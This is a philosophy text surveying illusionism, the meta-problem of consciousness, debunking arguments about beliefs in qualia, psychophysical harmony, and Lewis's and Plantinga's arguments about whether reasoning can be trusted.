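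That doesn't follow from the story alone. Chase may be wrong about how the coffee tasted six years ago and still know how it tastes now. In the thin sense, qualia are just what tasting the coffee is like for him, and the story gives us no reason to think he has none.

### What illusionists deny and what they keep

In *Illusionism as a Theory of Consciousness*, Frankish (2016) rejects qualia in the thin sense too. He compares them with psychokinesis, the supposed power to move things by thought. If someone seemed to have this power, we could revise physics to allow for it, look for a known force that would explain it, or treat it as a trick and try to find out how it works. Dualists and panpsychists take the first approach to consciousness, and most physicalists take the second. Frankish takes the third, which he named illusionism.

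Suppose a woman burns her hand on a pan. Her brain registers the damage, her attention goes to her hand, she badly wants the pain to stop, and she says that it hurts. Illusionists accept all of this, but they think introspection cannot follow the details, so it represents her whole complicated state as having one simple, awful feel. Frankish calls the physical properties that introspection misrepresents as qualia "quasi-phenomenal". On his view, the woman's state has these properties but no such feel.

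Frankish uses "experience" for the state itself, so he can say that experiences are real, according to Closer to Truth's *Frankish's Illusionism*. He also expects people to go on talking about how experiences feel. Similarly, a theatregoer can meaningfully say that King Lear's anguish was heartbreaking even though nobody on the stage was in anguish.

*The Ethical Implications of Illusionism* (Frankish, 2024) discusses the worry that illusionism has unacceptable ethical consequences. An illusionist can say that a person's pain matters, whether or not it has qualia, because the person is desperate for it to stop. This will satisfy someone who thinks pain is bad because of what it does to a person, but many people think it is bad because of how it feels.

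Since illusionists think nobody has qualia, they have to say that we are all zombies. But Frankish denies that zombies would be "dark inside". He argues, much as Dennett did with zimboes, that they would have the same impression of a rich inner life as we do.

Frankish also presents other physicalists with a dilemma. Most of them say that qualia are real but not private, intrinsic or impossible to put into words. He asks what qualia are without those features. If they are only properties that make people judge that their experiences have a feel, these physicalists are in effect illusionists. If they are anything more, these physicalists still have to explain them. A realist, meaning someone who thinks qualia exist, can reply that she doesn't need a definition because she can point to examples, such as the hurt of a burn and the taste of coffee. Frankish can accept the examples and say that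 what they have in common is quasi-phenomenal. Neither the examples nor his demand for a description settles whether qualia exist.

His positive argument is that qualia fit so badly with the rest of science that, if we could be mistaken about them, we probably are. He thinks we could be mistaken, because we can think about a property only if the brain represents it, and we cannot use introspection to check whether introspection is accurate. He adds that we would believe in qualia whether or not they existed, which is a reason to distrust the belief.

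If Frankish is right, we have to explain why experiences seem so vividly to have qualia, instead of how the brain produces qualia. He calls this new task the illusion problem. The explanation cannot be that the brain produces an inner feeling of having qualia, since that feeling would raise the hard problem again.

### The meta-problem

*The Meta-Problem of Consciousness* (Chalmers, 2018) asks a similar question, why people think and say that there is a hard problem, without assuming that anything is an illusion. Chalmers calls this the meta-problem. Saying "I can't see how consciousness could be physical" is behaviour, so if physical processes explain all behaviour, the meta-problem is strictly one of the easy problems. To keep it one, he asks for an explanation that does not mention consciousness, which rules out answering that people find consciousness puzzling because it is puzzling.

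It is unclear how many people share the puzzlement. In a 2018 study, Sara Gottlieb and Tania Lombrozo found that people thought things tied to subjective experience would be relatively hard for science to explain. But Chalmers knew of no experiments on whether people find zombies conceivable or think that Mary learns something.

One proposed explanation starts from the fact that a brain needs to keep track of its own states, and a simplified model is enough for this. The neuroscientist Michael Graziano thinks that one such model represents attention. When someone attends to an apple, many processes in her brain select and handle information about it. The model leaves out these processes and represents a simple relation between her and the apple, which she calls awareness. Dennett makes a similar point with the icons on a computer screen, which help people use the machine although it has no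 little folders inside.

Chalmers thinks that our inability to observe the brain's workings through introspection only partly explains why experience seems non-physical. The philosopher David Armstrong had compared our situation to a stage illusion in which a cloth hides a woman's head and she appears to have none. Armstrong suggested that we fail to notice that experience is physical and conclude that it is not. But people whose heads we can't see do not usually look headless. Introspection also tells us nothing about how the brain stores the belief that Paris is in France, and few people find that belief mysterious in the way they find pain mysterious. A full explanation must also say what is special about experiences.

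Another proposal compares introspection to colour vision. A tomato reflects light of different wavelengths in complicated proportions, but the visual system need only record where the colour falls on red–green, blue–yellow and brightness scales. Because these scales are separate from those for size and position, colours seem to be simple extra qualities spread over the surfaces of things. Many philosophers think surfaces have no such qualities. The philosopher Derk Pereboom suggests that introspection may misrepresent experiences in the same way, as having simple qualities that they lack.

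This may explain why beliefs seem less mysterious. The brain can represent a belief by its content, such as that the cat is on the mat, without inventing a new quality. But Chalmers points out that many philosophers deny that an experience of a green leaf even seems to have a quality of its own. They notice only the green of the leaf and their awareness of it. He therefore suggests that the brain represents us as standing in a simple relation of awareness to simple qualities, and as knowing about this relation directly. He admits that this is closer to carefully describing what needs explaining than to explaining it.

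### A robot that cannot explain its own inputs

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz proposes a more specific mechanism in *From Sensor Variables to Phenomenal Facts*. He thinks our puzzlement comes from a method the brain uses to process sensory input, and that any agent using this method would be puzzled, even in a purely physical world.

A simple robot illustrates the idea. It has to find out whether a ball is red or white, and it assigns each color the same probability. It also assigns a 10% probability to the lamp above the ball being red, which would make a white ball look red. Its camera can end up in one of two states. The engineers give the robot two labels, A and B, and make it certain of one or the other depending on the camera's state. They also tell it which label to expect in each situation. If the robot had to reason about the camera's voltages instead, it would need a theory of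 cameras before it could learn anything by looking.

| Ball | Lamp | Probability before looking | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | White | 45% | A |
| Red | Red | 5% | A |
| White | White | 45% | B |
| White | Red | 5% | A |

When the robot becomes certain of A, it rules out the third row. The other rows add up to 55%, and the ball is red in 50 of those 55 points, so the robot is about 91% sure that the ball is red. If it had already known that the lamp was red, A would have left it only 50% sure. The labels therefore let the robot combine what it sees with whatever else it knows, which a fixed rule such as "when the camera is in this state, be 91% sure of red" would not.

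If the robot then learns all of physics, including a full description of its own circuits, it still cannot deduce A from this description, because nobody defined A in physical terms. It can suppose without contradiction that its circuits are the same but A is false, or that B is true instead. Yet when it looks at a red ball, it is completely certain of A and can give no further reason. If it could discuss philosophy, it might say that it directly knows something that physics leaves out. A robot whose camera had never produced A would be in much the same position as Mary.

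Schwarz concludes that nothing in objective reality makes claims about qualia true. But he thinks it is fine to keep having beliefs about qualia and talking about them, and compares his view to the theory that moral judgements do not describe moral facts. The function of beliefs about qualia is to help us update our other beliefs. An agent that gave every claim about qualia a probability of zero could no longer learn from its senses.

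This is an unusually clear account of how a physical system could be certain of something it could not derive from physics. It also suggests why beliefs are less puzzling than sensations, since only sensory inputs need labels. We would still need evidence that brains work this way. A type B physicalist could accept the account but say that A refers to a state of the camera, which the robot knows about in two unconnected ways. So the mechanism does not favour illusionism over the view that we have two concepts of one state. A realist will object that the robot could do all this without anything looking red to it.

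Luke Muehlhauser and Buck Shlegeris wrote a small program that produced reports about experience somewhat like ours. According to Chalmers, they built it around a theorem prover, a program that draws logical conclusions, and used principles from his work and Kammerer's. He thought it suggested a research programme of building systems whose reports about experience closely match people's, since the mechanism of such a system would be a candidate solution to the meta-problem. He also inferred that we should be careful about treating a machine's puzzlement over consciousness as a sign that it is conscious, since most people would deny that such a simple program is conscious.

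The meta-problem matters for realists too. Chalmers argues that if consciousness exists, whatever produces it should help explain why people say they have it. This is awkward for integrated information theory, which implies that a computer simulation of a conscious system could make all the same reports without any integrated information. It is therefore unclear what integrated information contributes to the reports. Workspace theory does better, because people can report only what is widely available in the brain, but it has yet to explain why people find consciousness puzzling.

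### Whether seeming to hurt is hurting

Many philosophers think illusionism makes no sense. A straight stick can look bent in water, but Galen Strawson holds that "to seem to feel pain is to be in pain" (quoted in Shabasson 2024, *Having Experience and Knowing Experience*). John Searle likewise says that with consciousness, the appearance is the reality.

Frankish replies that "seem" has two meanings. Seeming to feel pain can mean having an experience that feels like pain, which does involve a feeling. Frankish instead means that the brain represents itself as having a painful feel, and this representation can be false. Chalmers accepts that this is coherent. He gives the example of people who think they see everything in front of them in detail, when they see little detail outside the centre of their view. Their mistake could be just a false judgement, without any extra experience of detail.

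Shabasson turns the objection against its proponents by imagining a chamber that makes people wrong about their own feelings. On one setting, a woman experiences terrible pain, but it seems to her to be intense pleasure, and she remembers it as pleasure. On the other, she experiences pleasure that seems to her to be terrible pain. Shabasson expects everyone to choose the first. If so, he argues, only how things seem to the woman matters, and the supposed experience behind it does nothing.

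This is a good argument against the view that we could be completely wrong about how we feel. Strawson would say it supports him, because the chamber is impossible and whatever seems to the woman to be pleasure is pleasure. Shabasson argues that views on which we cannot be wrong are incoherent too, but the chamber alone does not show this.

Chalmers thinks illusionism is false rather than incoherent, and gives a very short argument.

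1. People sometimes feel pain.
2. If illusionism is true, nobody feels pain.
3. So illusionism is false.

An illusionist can say that people do feel pain, in the sense that they are in a state with the usual causes and effects. Chalmers replies that we obviously feel pain in a different sense, and that an illusionist should admit to denying something obvious. She can answer that her theory predicts he will find it obvious. He agrees, but says his evidence is the pain itself, not the fact that he finds it obvious.

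Neither side can now persuade the other without assuming something the other denies. Chalmers's first premise is more certain than almost any other in philosophy, so it is reasonable to rely on it. But his answer would be less satisfying if a complete theory of the brain explained our certainty without mentioning how pain feels.

### Why the illusion would be so hard to disbelieve

In the Müller-Lyer illusion, one of two equal lines looks longer because of the arrowheads at its ends. It still looks longer after we measure it, but we easily believe that the lines are equal. Most people also accept fairly easily that colours might not be in objects in the way they seem to be, but many find it absurd that their pains might have no feel. Kammerer, in *Can you believe it?*, argues that illusionists must explain this difference, and that the theories of Graziano and Pereboom fail to do so. He adds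 that if illusionists could explain it, they could say that illusionism seems incredible because of how our minds work, and that this should not count against it.

Kammerer suggests that people resist the idea that experiences are illusions because of how we think about illusions. We normally take an illusion to affect us just as the real thing would. If perceiving a pain correctly involves feeling it, an illusion of pain would have to involve feeling it too, so the idea that pain is an illusion seems contradictory. Chalmers thinks this explains only part of the resistance, because people find it just as hard to believe that nobody has any experiences, a claim that does not use the word "illusion".

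Another possible answer comes from Schwarz's robot, which cannot stop being certain of its labels without losing the use of its camera. This explains why the certainty would persist, as the look of the lines does, but not why we can't believe on reflection that it is misleading. The psychologist Nicholas Humphrey proposes that natural selection strengthened the illusion because creatures that seem to themselves to have a magical inner life take more interest in staying alive. That might explain why the illusion is vivid, but not why the idea that it is an illusion should seem absurd. Kammerer's question remains a serious difficulty for illusionists.

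Frankish (2016), in *Not Disillusioned*, agrees that we have a powerful intuition that qualia are real. But he thinks that while we know so little about the neuroscience of consciousness, the rational policy is to distrust that intuition and see how far illusionist research gets. Tartaglia, in *What is at Stake in Illusionism?*, fears that physicalists who distrust the intuition will end up doubting much else.

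### Whether "consciousness" is a good concept

*What if ‘consciousness’ isn’t real?* (Bayne, 2026) raises a different doubt, suggesting that scientists may have made so little progress in deciding whether babies, bees or machines are conscious because "consciousness" is the wrong concept to use. Researchers use the word variously to mean sentience, awareness and experience. They can try to define it with examples, such as tasting a strawberry or feeling sand between the toes, but these may not share any underlying nature that sets them apart from everything else in the mind.

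Bayne also notes that people have often managed without the concept of phenomenal consciousness. The philosopher Kathleen Wilkes argued in 1988 that ancient Greek, Mandarin, Croatian and English before the seventeenth century had no word for it. In Mapudungun, an indigenous language of Chile, the nearest word, *rakizuam*, also covers awareness of one's dependence on other people and on nature. Bayne says this settles nothing by itself, since these languages had no word for quarks either. But it does suggest that we should not assume every theory of the mind must include consciousness.

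The example of jade shows how Bayne's suspicion differs from illusionism. Chemists discovered that people had used the word "jade" for two different minerals, so it is a poor category for chemistry, but the stones were real. Similarly, if Bayne is right, tasting a strawberry and feeling sand may be different kinds of state that we have wrongly grouped together, or we may have left out states that belong with them. An illusionist says that neither state has the felt quality it seems to have, even if they do belong together.

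Replacing the concept of consciousness could make questions about bees and machines easier to study, because researchers could ask about more specific abilities or states. But it would not obviously remove the hard problem, because someone who stopped using the word "consciousness" could still ask why activity in her brain comes with the taste of a strawberry.

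## Whether beliefs about qualia can be trusted

Illusionists argue that we would believe in qualia whether or not we had any. This is a problem for people who think that qualia are real and nonphysical, because many of them accept the same account of the brain. When a woman says "I am in pain", nerve signals move her lips and tongue. If causal closure is true, those signals have physical causes, which have earlier physical causes, and all of them can be fully explained without mentioning how the pain feels. Her zombie twin says the same words for the same reasons and is wrong, so people who hold this view need to explain how the woman knows that she is right.

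Chalmers (1996), in *The Conscious Mind*, called this the paradox of phenomenal judgement and considered it the greatest tension in views like his own. It arises from four claims, all of which he thought were probably true.

1. The physical world is causally closed.
2. People's judgements about consciousness follow from the physical facts.
3. Consciousness itself does not follow from the physical facts.
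4. We know that we are conscious.

He uses "judgement" to mean only what a person shares with her zombie twin, such as a tendency to say "I am in pain" when asked. Lines 1 and 2 imply that physics can explain these judgements, and line 3 implies that it can do so without appealing to consciousness. The four claims are consistent, but it is hard to see how we could know about something that plays no part in explaining why we believe in it.

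The problem is less serious for judgements about other things. When the woman sees a red book and thinks "That is red", her thought is about the book, so it is not very surprising if we can explain it by how her eyes and brain respond to the book. But when she thinks "I am having an experience of red", we expect the experience to be part of the reason she thinks so, just as the existence of stars is part of the reason astronomers believe in stars. We can explain why people believe in UFOs without supposing that they exist, and most of us take this as a reason to doubt that they do.

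### Experience as its own evidence

Chalmers thought this way of explaining beliefs away was the most powerful argument for denying that consciousness is anything more than physical, but he rejected the comparison with UFOs. People suppose there are UFOs to explain lights in the sky and marks on the ground, so once they have a better explanation, they have no reason to believe in UFOs. But nobody supposes she is in pain to explain why she says "ouch". The pain is one of the things she wants to explain, and she would still want to explain it if she knew exactly why she said "ouch".

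He answers that having an experience justifies the belief that one is having it. The woman is acquainted with her pain just by having it, and this gives her evidence her zombie twin doesn't have. He also thinks that an experience can be part of the belief about it. If so, the woman and her twin say the same words but don't have quite the same belief. She can still make mistakes, for example when she is distracted, because being acquainted with an experience is not the same as forming a correct belief about it.

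A dualist could give a less ambitious answer based on reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. If laws of nature connect brain states with feelings, then the brain state that makes the woman say she is in pain normally comes with pain, so her belief is reliable. Chalmers thinks this makes her knowledge too weak. Someone who sees a chair cannot completely rule out that she is a brain in a vat whose experiences come from a computer. If the woman's belief were only reliable, she would be equally unable to rule out that the laws had failed and she felt nothing. But philosophers who invent skeptical scenarios always leave the person's experiences unchanged, and Chalmers thinks this is because those experiences are part of the evidence that a scenario has to fit.

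The obvious objection is that she would have formed the same judgement without the pain. Chalmers replies that this does not matter, because she has evidence for the judgement and her twin does not.

This answer is incomplete, because people can have good evidence for a belief without basing the belief on it. Suppose a juror has read a convincing fingerprint report but votes to convict only because he dislikes the defendant's face. His verdict is correct, but he didn't base it on the evidence. If pain has no effects, the woman's judgement seems to be like the juror's verdict. Chalmers can reply that her pain is part of her belief, whereas the fingerprint report was not part of the verdict. That may justify her belief, but her pain would still not affect what she says or anything else her brain does.

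Pautz (2020), in *Consciousness and Coincidence*, doubts that acquaintance can explain our certainty about our experiences. We could presumably have been acquainted with the redness of a tomato itself, not just with our experience of it. Even then, someone who heard a strong but misleading argument that nothing is coloured ought to become less sure that the tomato was red. So acquaintance with a thing does not always entitle us to be certain of it. Pautz is still inclined to think we can be certain of our experiences, but suspects this may be a fact nobody can explain.

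Memory is another difficulty. The woman is not acquainted today with yesterday's headache, and if the headache had no effects, it did not cause her memory of it. Chalmers suggests that yesterday's brain state caused the memory, and that this is enough if her belief yesterday was justified by acquaintance. He adds that if someone insists memory requires a causal link to the headache itself, we can say she "pseudo-remembers" it. But if she had been a zombie yesterday, her memory today would be exactly the same. Acquaintance can therefore make her certain only of what she feels now, and she has to rely on the laws that connect brains with feelings to know what she felt earlier.

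### Yudkowsky's argument

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence and reasoning, attacked Chalmers's answer in *Zombies! Zombies?* (2008). He thinks zombies seem possible at first because we picture consciousness as someone inside us who listens to our thoughts but does nothing. But when a person closes her eyes, notices that she is aware, and says "I am aware that I am aware", her awareness certainly seems to have affected her lips.

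Yudkowsky argues that we can know about something only if it helps to produce our belief in it. He illustrates this with a black box that aliens leave you as a gift. You conclude that the box has no effects because it does not boil water or turn lead into gold. But you can see it and feel its weight, so it does have effects, and without them you could not have known it was there. The aliens have also left a second box in your living room that really has no effects, and you have no idea that it exists. Yudkowsky thinks qualia, as epiphenomenalists describe them, would be like the second box.

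Yudkowsky then applies this to the reply that experience justifies the belief. Even if some inner part of Chalmers knows directly that he is conscious, the physical part of him wrote the book, and it would have written the same book in a world without consciousness. Yudkowsky calls this physical part the "outer Chalmers" and says it has no good reason for what it writes. If what it writes is still true, that is because the laws of our world happen to add consciousness to brains like his, which Yudkowsky calls a separate miracle. He was thinking partly about how to design an AI that can inspect and change itself. If such an AI found that part of it recorded a claim for reasons unrelated to whether the claim was true, it would treat this as a fault and correct it.

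The requirement that a thing must help to produce our belief in it is too strict as a general rule. We know that the sun will rise tomorrow, although tomorrow's sunrise has not caused anything yet, because past sunrises affected us and we have learned how the earth moves. The epiphenomenalist might say that we know about qualia in a similarly indirect way, through the brain states that cause them. But when Jackson gave up his belief in nonphysical qualia, he objected that we could not have learned about such a link if no quale had ever affected us. A weaker form of Yudkowsky's argument therefore still holds, and the epiphenomenalist can answer it only by insisting that acquaintance is an exception.

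Chalmers replied in an online comment that Yudkowsky's argument is against epiphenomenalism, not the possibility of zombies. He accepts that zombies are possible but has not committed himself to epiphenomenalism. He takes the zombie argument to show that epiphenomenalism, interactionism or Russellian monism is true. Chalmers doubted that anyone had a conclusive argument against epiphenomenalism, but refuting it would still leave the other two.

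He had given John Perry a similar answer in *Imagination, Indexicality, and Intensions*, pointing out that many philosophers who reject epiphenomenalism accept one of the two premises of the zombie argument. For example, Block and Levine accept that zombies are conceivable, and David Lewis accepted that what is conceivable in the relevant sense is possible. This shows that neither premise assumes epiphenomenalism, but someone who accepts both still has to explain what experience does.

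Yudkowsky agrees that the problem arises only for epiphenomenalists. He thinks Descartes's view was simpler than theirs, because anyone who believes in a nonphysical consciousness may as well believe that it causes our talk about consciousness. In 1989, the physicist Avshalom Elitzur argued that since people talk about consciousness, the laws of physics must be incomplete. Yudkowsky does not draw this conclusion, because he expects a physical explanation of consciousness.

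Interactionists and Russellian monists can hold that experience affects behavior and that zombies are still possible, because something else could cause the same behavior in a zombie world. For a Russellian monist, experience might be what carries out certain physical processes in our brains, while something without any feeling carries out the same processes in a zombie. Experience then helps produce the words "I am in pain". But the words would have been the same if something else had played that role, so a weaker version of Yudkowsky's complaint still applies.

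### The debunking argument

In his 2018 article on the meta-problem, Chalmers turned the complaint into a general argument. He compared it with arguments about morality, such as Richard Joyce's argument that moral beliefs are unjustified because they result from evolutionary pressures.

1. There is a correct explanation of our beliefs about consciousness that is independent of consciousness.
2. If there is such an explanation, those beliefs are not justified.
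3. So our beliefs about consciousness are not justified.

Anyone who accepted the conclusion would have little reason to go on believing in consciousness, though the conclusion is not quite that consciousness is an illusion. Chalmers repeats his earlier answers. Line 1 is false if experiences are part of our beliefs about them, because then no explanation of those beliefs is independent of consciousness. Line 2 is false if acquaintance justifies the beliefs, whatever caused them.

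He also argues that the word "independent" is ambiguous. Physicists could explain why someone believes there is a table in front of her by describing atoms, light and neurons, without mentioning a table. Her brain could also have reached the same state with no table there, as in a hallucination. Nobody concludes that her belief is unjustified, because the atoms make up a table and the table caused her belief. Line 2 is plausible only if consciousness neither causes our beliefs nor makes up any part of what causes them, and a physical explanation of our beliefs does not show that it meets this condition.

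The example of the table suggests that physicalists who believe in qualia avoid the paradox. If pain is a brain state, and that brain state makes the woman say she is in pain, then the pain caused her report. However, Chalmers had argued in 1996 that the paradox was almost as serious for type B physicalists, who think that pain is a brain state but that nobody could deduce this. A description of the atoms implicitly includes the table, because a perfect reasoner could deduce from it that there was a table, but the same reasoner could not deduce from a description of the neurons that anything hurt. On this view, the explanation of the woman's report leaves out the pain even if the pain is in fact a brain state.

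The physicalist's explanation of why people believe they are in pain fits a conceivable zombie equally well, so it does not show that the belief is true. This is a problem only if justification requires an explanation that does. If justification requires only that the pain caused the belief, the physicalist has what she needs. The physicalist seems to have the better case, because we do not normally require someone who knows there is water in her glass to be able to deduce that it is water from an explanation of her belief.

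Chalmers himself was not fully satisfied with his replies, and he gave a second version of the argument to show why.

1. There is an explanation of our intuitions about consciousness that is independent of consciousness.
2. If there is, and the intuitions are correct, then it is a coincidence that they are correct.
3. It is not a coincidence.
4. So our intuitions about consciousness are not correct.

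This version avoids two of the earlier replies. Intuitions here are tendencies to judge and say things, so experience is not part of them. And even if acquaintance justified our beliefs, that would not explain why our brains also tend to produce true statements. Chalmers can still say that consciousness helps to cause the intuitions, but if anything with the same structure would have produced them, it can seem lucky that consciousness was the cause. He concluded that neither realists nor illusionists have a truly satisfactory answer to the charge that their view is absurd.

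White (2021) argues in *The Hard Problem Isn't Getting Any Easier* that realists have less to fear. Besides people's reports, our reasons to believe in consciousness include what we find when we attend to our own experiences. And even if the reports were our only evidence, a purely physical process could have produced them without having actually done so. For example, a photograph of a footprint might be genuine even though someone could have faked it. But this second argument helps only realists who think that nonphysical experiences help produce the reports. Someone who thinks that experiences are nonphysical but accepts the causal closure of the physical has already agreed that a purely physical process is enough to produce the reports.

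White also doubts that explaining our reports will tell us which theory of consciousness is true. Suppose neuroscientists discover which brain process makes people say that consciousness is puzzling. A dualist can say that nonphysical experiences accompany the process or carry out part of it. A physicalist who believes in qualia can say that experiences are identical to some of the states involved. An illusionist can say that the process misrepresents the brain as having experiences. White argues that we could not choose between these descriptions without already having a view about the hard problem.

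He is probably right that no such discovery would force everyone to agree, but it could make some views less attractive. For example, if the process turned out to be simple and worked the same way in a small computer program, an illusionist could more easily say that nothing more was going on in us, and a dualist would have another case in which true and false reports had the same kind of cause.

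### When a match counts as lucky

Chalmers suggests that our intuitions seem to be correct by luck whenever the processes behind them could have occurred without consciousness. Pautz gives a counterexample. Suppose that pain is a carbon-based brain state, and that creatures with silicon brains might have evolved who processed information exactly as we do. They would say "I am in pain" without being in pain, because they would lack the carbon-based state. So the processes that produce our reports could have occurred without pain. Yet we are lucky only in being made of carbon, which is very different from the luck of a monkey that types a line of Shakespeare. An identity theorist can add that the silicon creatures know their own states as well as we know ours and are no worse off.

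Pautz thinks that a troubling coincidence requires three assumptions.

1. Experiences are distinct from all physical and functional states.
2. Some experiences give us reasons by their very nature. Pain gives us a reason to want it to stop, and an experience of red gives us a reason to believe that we are experiencing red.
3. The physical world is causally closed.

If all three are true, our experiences have no influence on our brains, yet our brains make us do and say what our experiences give us reason to do and say. Pautz calls this match normative harmony. It could have failed in many ways. The laws of nature might have paired every brain state with the same feeling of floating in a lukewarm pool, and people would still have sorted paints, written novels and complained of toothache. Or the laws might have swapped pleasant and disgusting tastes, so that oranges tasted like rotten meat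 while people ate them eagerly and called them delicious.

Some physicalists face this problem too. They think that experiences are distinct from brain states but that basic laws connect the two in every possible world. On this view, oranges could not have tasted of rotten meat to us. But the laws still pair each brain state with an experience that makes sense of what the brain state causes, and calling the laws necessary does not explain why they follow this pattern.

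An identity theorist can reject the first two assumptions. If pain is a pattern of firing neurons, it is hard to see how it could give anyone a reason by its nature. She can say that pain is bad because people want it to stop. Trying to stop it is part of what wanting it to stop means, so it is no coincidence that people try. An interactionist can instead reject closure and say that pain makes people pull away because it gives them a reason to.

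Pautz rejects the identity theorist's solution because he finds it obvious that some experiences are good or bad in themselves and that experiences are not patterns of neurons. He thinks illusionism may not help either, because if the illusion of being in pain is itself a reason to avoid that illusion, we still have to explain why people avoid it. He admits he has no good answer and finds the problem deeply troubling.

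### Psychophysical harmony

In *Psychophysical Harmony*, the philosophers Brian Cutter and Dustin Crummett use this match to argue for the existence of God. They point out that experiences come with behaviour they justify, as when pain comes with avoidance, and with reports they make true, as when someone says she is in a certain state and she is. They say that our pairing of feelings with brain states is strikingly fortunate among all the conceivable ones. They begin by assuming dualism and closure but argue that the problem remains if we relax these assumptions.

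James had used the match between pain and harm to argue that feelings have effects. The newer argument starts from the idea that even this would not be enough, because pain might have had the effect of attracting us. It can be written as a comparison of probabilities. Let *H* be the fact that feelings and behaviour match, *T* the hypothesis that God exists, and *N* the hypothesis that there is nothing like God. Then

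*P*(*T* | *H*) / *P*(*N* | *H*) = [*P*(*T*) / *P*(*N*)] × [*P*(*H* | *T*) / *P*(*H* | *N*)].

In other words, we multiply the initial odds of God's existence over *N* by how many times as likely the match is if God exists as it is under *N*. Suppose someone starts with a 1% belief in God and a 99% belief in *N*. If the match is ten times as likely given God, she should raise her belief in God to about 9%. If it is a thousand times as likely, she should raise it to about 91%. Her conclusion therefore depends mostly on how much more likely the match is given God.

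A theist can say that a good God would want creatures whose feelings make sense of their lives. Pain that warns someone to move her hand fits this well. It is less clear why God would pair a brain state with an agonising headache that the person cannot relieve, when a milder feeling could have come with the same behaviour. We can also ask why God's own actions match what God has reason to do. A theist may say this is part of God's nature, but then she too accepts one match between reasons and actions without further explanation.

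Panpsychists can explain the match between experiences and behaviour by saying that experiences have powers that suit them. According to Mørch, pain by its nature makes creatures try to avoid it, so there could not have been a world in which pain attracted them. White notes that this does not obviously imply that only pain could make creatures avoid things. If something without feeling could do so too, Mørch's view would explain why pain never attracts us, but not why we feel pain at all when we pull away. A stronger version, on which only experience could have these powers, would explain both facts, but it is hard to see how we could find out that it was true.

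Many physicalists think there is little to explain about why pain and avoidance go together. As in the dispute over James's argument, a functionalist can say that avoidance is part of what makes a state pain, so asking why the two go together is like asking why brakes slow things down. An identity theorist can say that pain is a certain brain state, so no other pairing was possible. These explanations are simpler than the alternatives, but only someone who already thinks physicalism can account for how pain feels can use them.

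A dualist who does not believe in God might hope that the match follows from a simple law, perhaps that similar brain states always produce similar experiences. Such a law would explain why red looks closer to orange than to green and why people say so, but not why oranges taste good, because all the pleasant and unpleasant tastes could swap places and keep the same similarities. A law that gave everyone a lukewarm feeling all the time would also be simpler, and it would not produce the match.

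One can also object that nobody can say how probable the match was to begin with. We can calculate how unlikely a monkey is to type a line of Shakespeare because we know how many keys there are and can assume that it hits them at random. But nobody has a list of all the conceivable laws connecting brains with feelings. There may be infinitely many that produce a match and infinitely many that do not, and we have no reason to treat them as equally likely. Without some assumption about how likely they are, *P*(*H* | *N*) has no definite value, and neither does the ratio on which the argument depends.

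Supporters can answer that we often recognise a coincidence without being able to calculate its probability. Someone who saw her name and address spelled out by a cloud would look for an explanation before asking how many shapes a cloud can have. But her judgement would rely on having seen many clouds that spelled nothing. We have only ever encountered one set of laws connecting brains with feelings, so our sense that most others would be chaotic comes from imagining them. The objection weakens the claim that harmony is strong evidence for God, but it does not explain the match or make it less odd for a dualist who accepts closure.

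The argument from harmony also requires us to know that our feelings match our behaviour. On Cutter and Crummett's starting assumptions, they would have written exactly the same article if oranges had tasted of rotten meat to them and pain had felt wonderful. So neither the article nor anything else people say can be evidence of this match. Only the experiences themselves can be evidence of it, which means the argument needs something like Chalmers's claim that we know our experiences by having them.

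## Whether reasoning about the world can be trusted

If qualia have no effects, a woman who says she is in pain would have said so even without the pain. Some philosophers have a similar worry about beliefs in general. When she works out that her train must be late, signals in her brain produce that conclusion according to the laws of physics, so her evidence may seem to play no part. Charles Darwin had a related doubt in 1881, because human minds developed from those of lower animals. "Would any one trust in the convictions of a monkey's mind", he asked in a letter that *You and me baby aint nothing but mammals* quotes.

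### Lewis and Anscombe on causes and reasons

In his book *Miracles* (1947), the writer C. S. Lewis turned this worry into an argument against naturalism, the view that nothing exists outside nature. Smilde (2011), in *What Lewis really did to Miracles*, traces how the argument changed. The first version runs roughly as follows.

1. If naturalism is true, irrational causes fully explain every thought.
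2. No thought is valid if irrational causes fully explain it.
3. So if naturalism is true, no thought is valid, including the thought that naturalism is true.

Naturalism would then be "a proof that there are no such things as proofs", which Lewis called nonsense.

The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe replied to Lewis at a debate in February 1948. She also rejected this kind of naturalism, but she thought his argument against it was bad. If drink makes a man believe that his neighbours are plotting against him, we should distrust the belief, since we know that drink produces unreasonable beliefs. But most natural causes are merely non-rational, and we have no similar evidence that beliefs caused by neurons are usually unreasonable.

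Anscombe also pointed out that "because" has two senses. The woman believes that her train is late because certain neurons fired, and also because it is ten past and the platform is empty. The first is a cause and the second is a justification, so both can be true. Similarly, a teacher can check a proof without knowing what happened in the student's brain.

Lewis accepted the distinction and used it in the revised edition of 1960. He asked how a justification could ever lead someone to hold a belief if non-rational causes were enough to produce it. He argued that knowing something requires the fact to determine what one thinks, and that this could not happen in a purely natural world. Anscombe wrote in 1981 that the new version better recognised the depth of the problem. She complained that Lewis had not explored this idea of knowing, but she thought nobody had yet explained how the grounds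 for a belief are connected to a person's actually holding it.

The revised argument is much better, because a belief can have good grounds without being based on them. The juror who convicts a man because of his face has not based his verdict on the fingerprint report, however convincing it is. But a physicalist can say that the woman's noticing the empty platform is itself a brain state, and that this state caused her belief. Physical causes can follow reasons in this way, as they do in a calculator, whose currents produce "12" from "7 + 5" and would have produced "13" from "7 + 6". Engineers designed the calculator to do this, but naturalists hold that nobody designed the brain, so they usually appeal to natural selection to explain why its causes follow good reasons.

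### Plantinga's argument

The American philosopher Alvin Plantinga argued in 1993 that natural selection does not explain why our ways of forming beliefs are reliable, because it favours animals that behave in useful ways, whatever they believe. Let *R* be the claim that our ways of forming beliefs are reliable, *N* naturalism, and *E* the claim that our minds evolved. *Conditional Probability and Defeat* (Merricks 2002) outlines the argument roughly as follows.

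1. The probability of *R* given *N* and *E* is low, or nobody can tell what it is.
2. So someone who believes *N* and *E* has a reason to stop believing *R*.
3. She has nothing that would cancel this reason.
4. If she stops believing *R*, she should stop believing everything else, including *N*.

This does not show that naturalism is false. Plantinga's claim is that nobody can rationally believe it together with evolution.

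Fitelson and Sober (1998), in *Plantinga's Probability Arguments Against Evolutionary Naturalism*, list the ways Plantinga thought beliefs might be related to behaviour. Beliefs might have no causal connection with behaviour, or they might be by-products of it or of its causes. They might also cause behaviour through their physical form and not their meaning. The philosopher Fred Dretske compared this to a soprano whose high note shatters a glass, whatever the word she is singing means. Since neurons affect one another electrically and chemically, the meaning of a belief may seem to play no part in causing behaviour, just as the exclusion argument suggests for pain.

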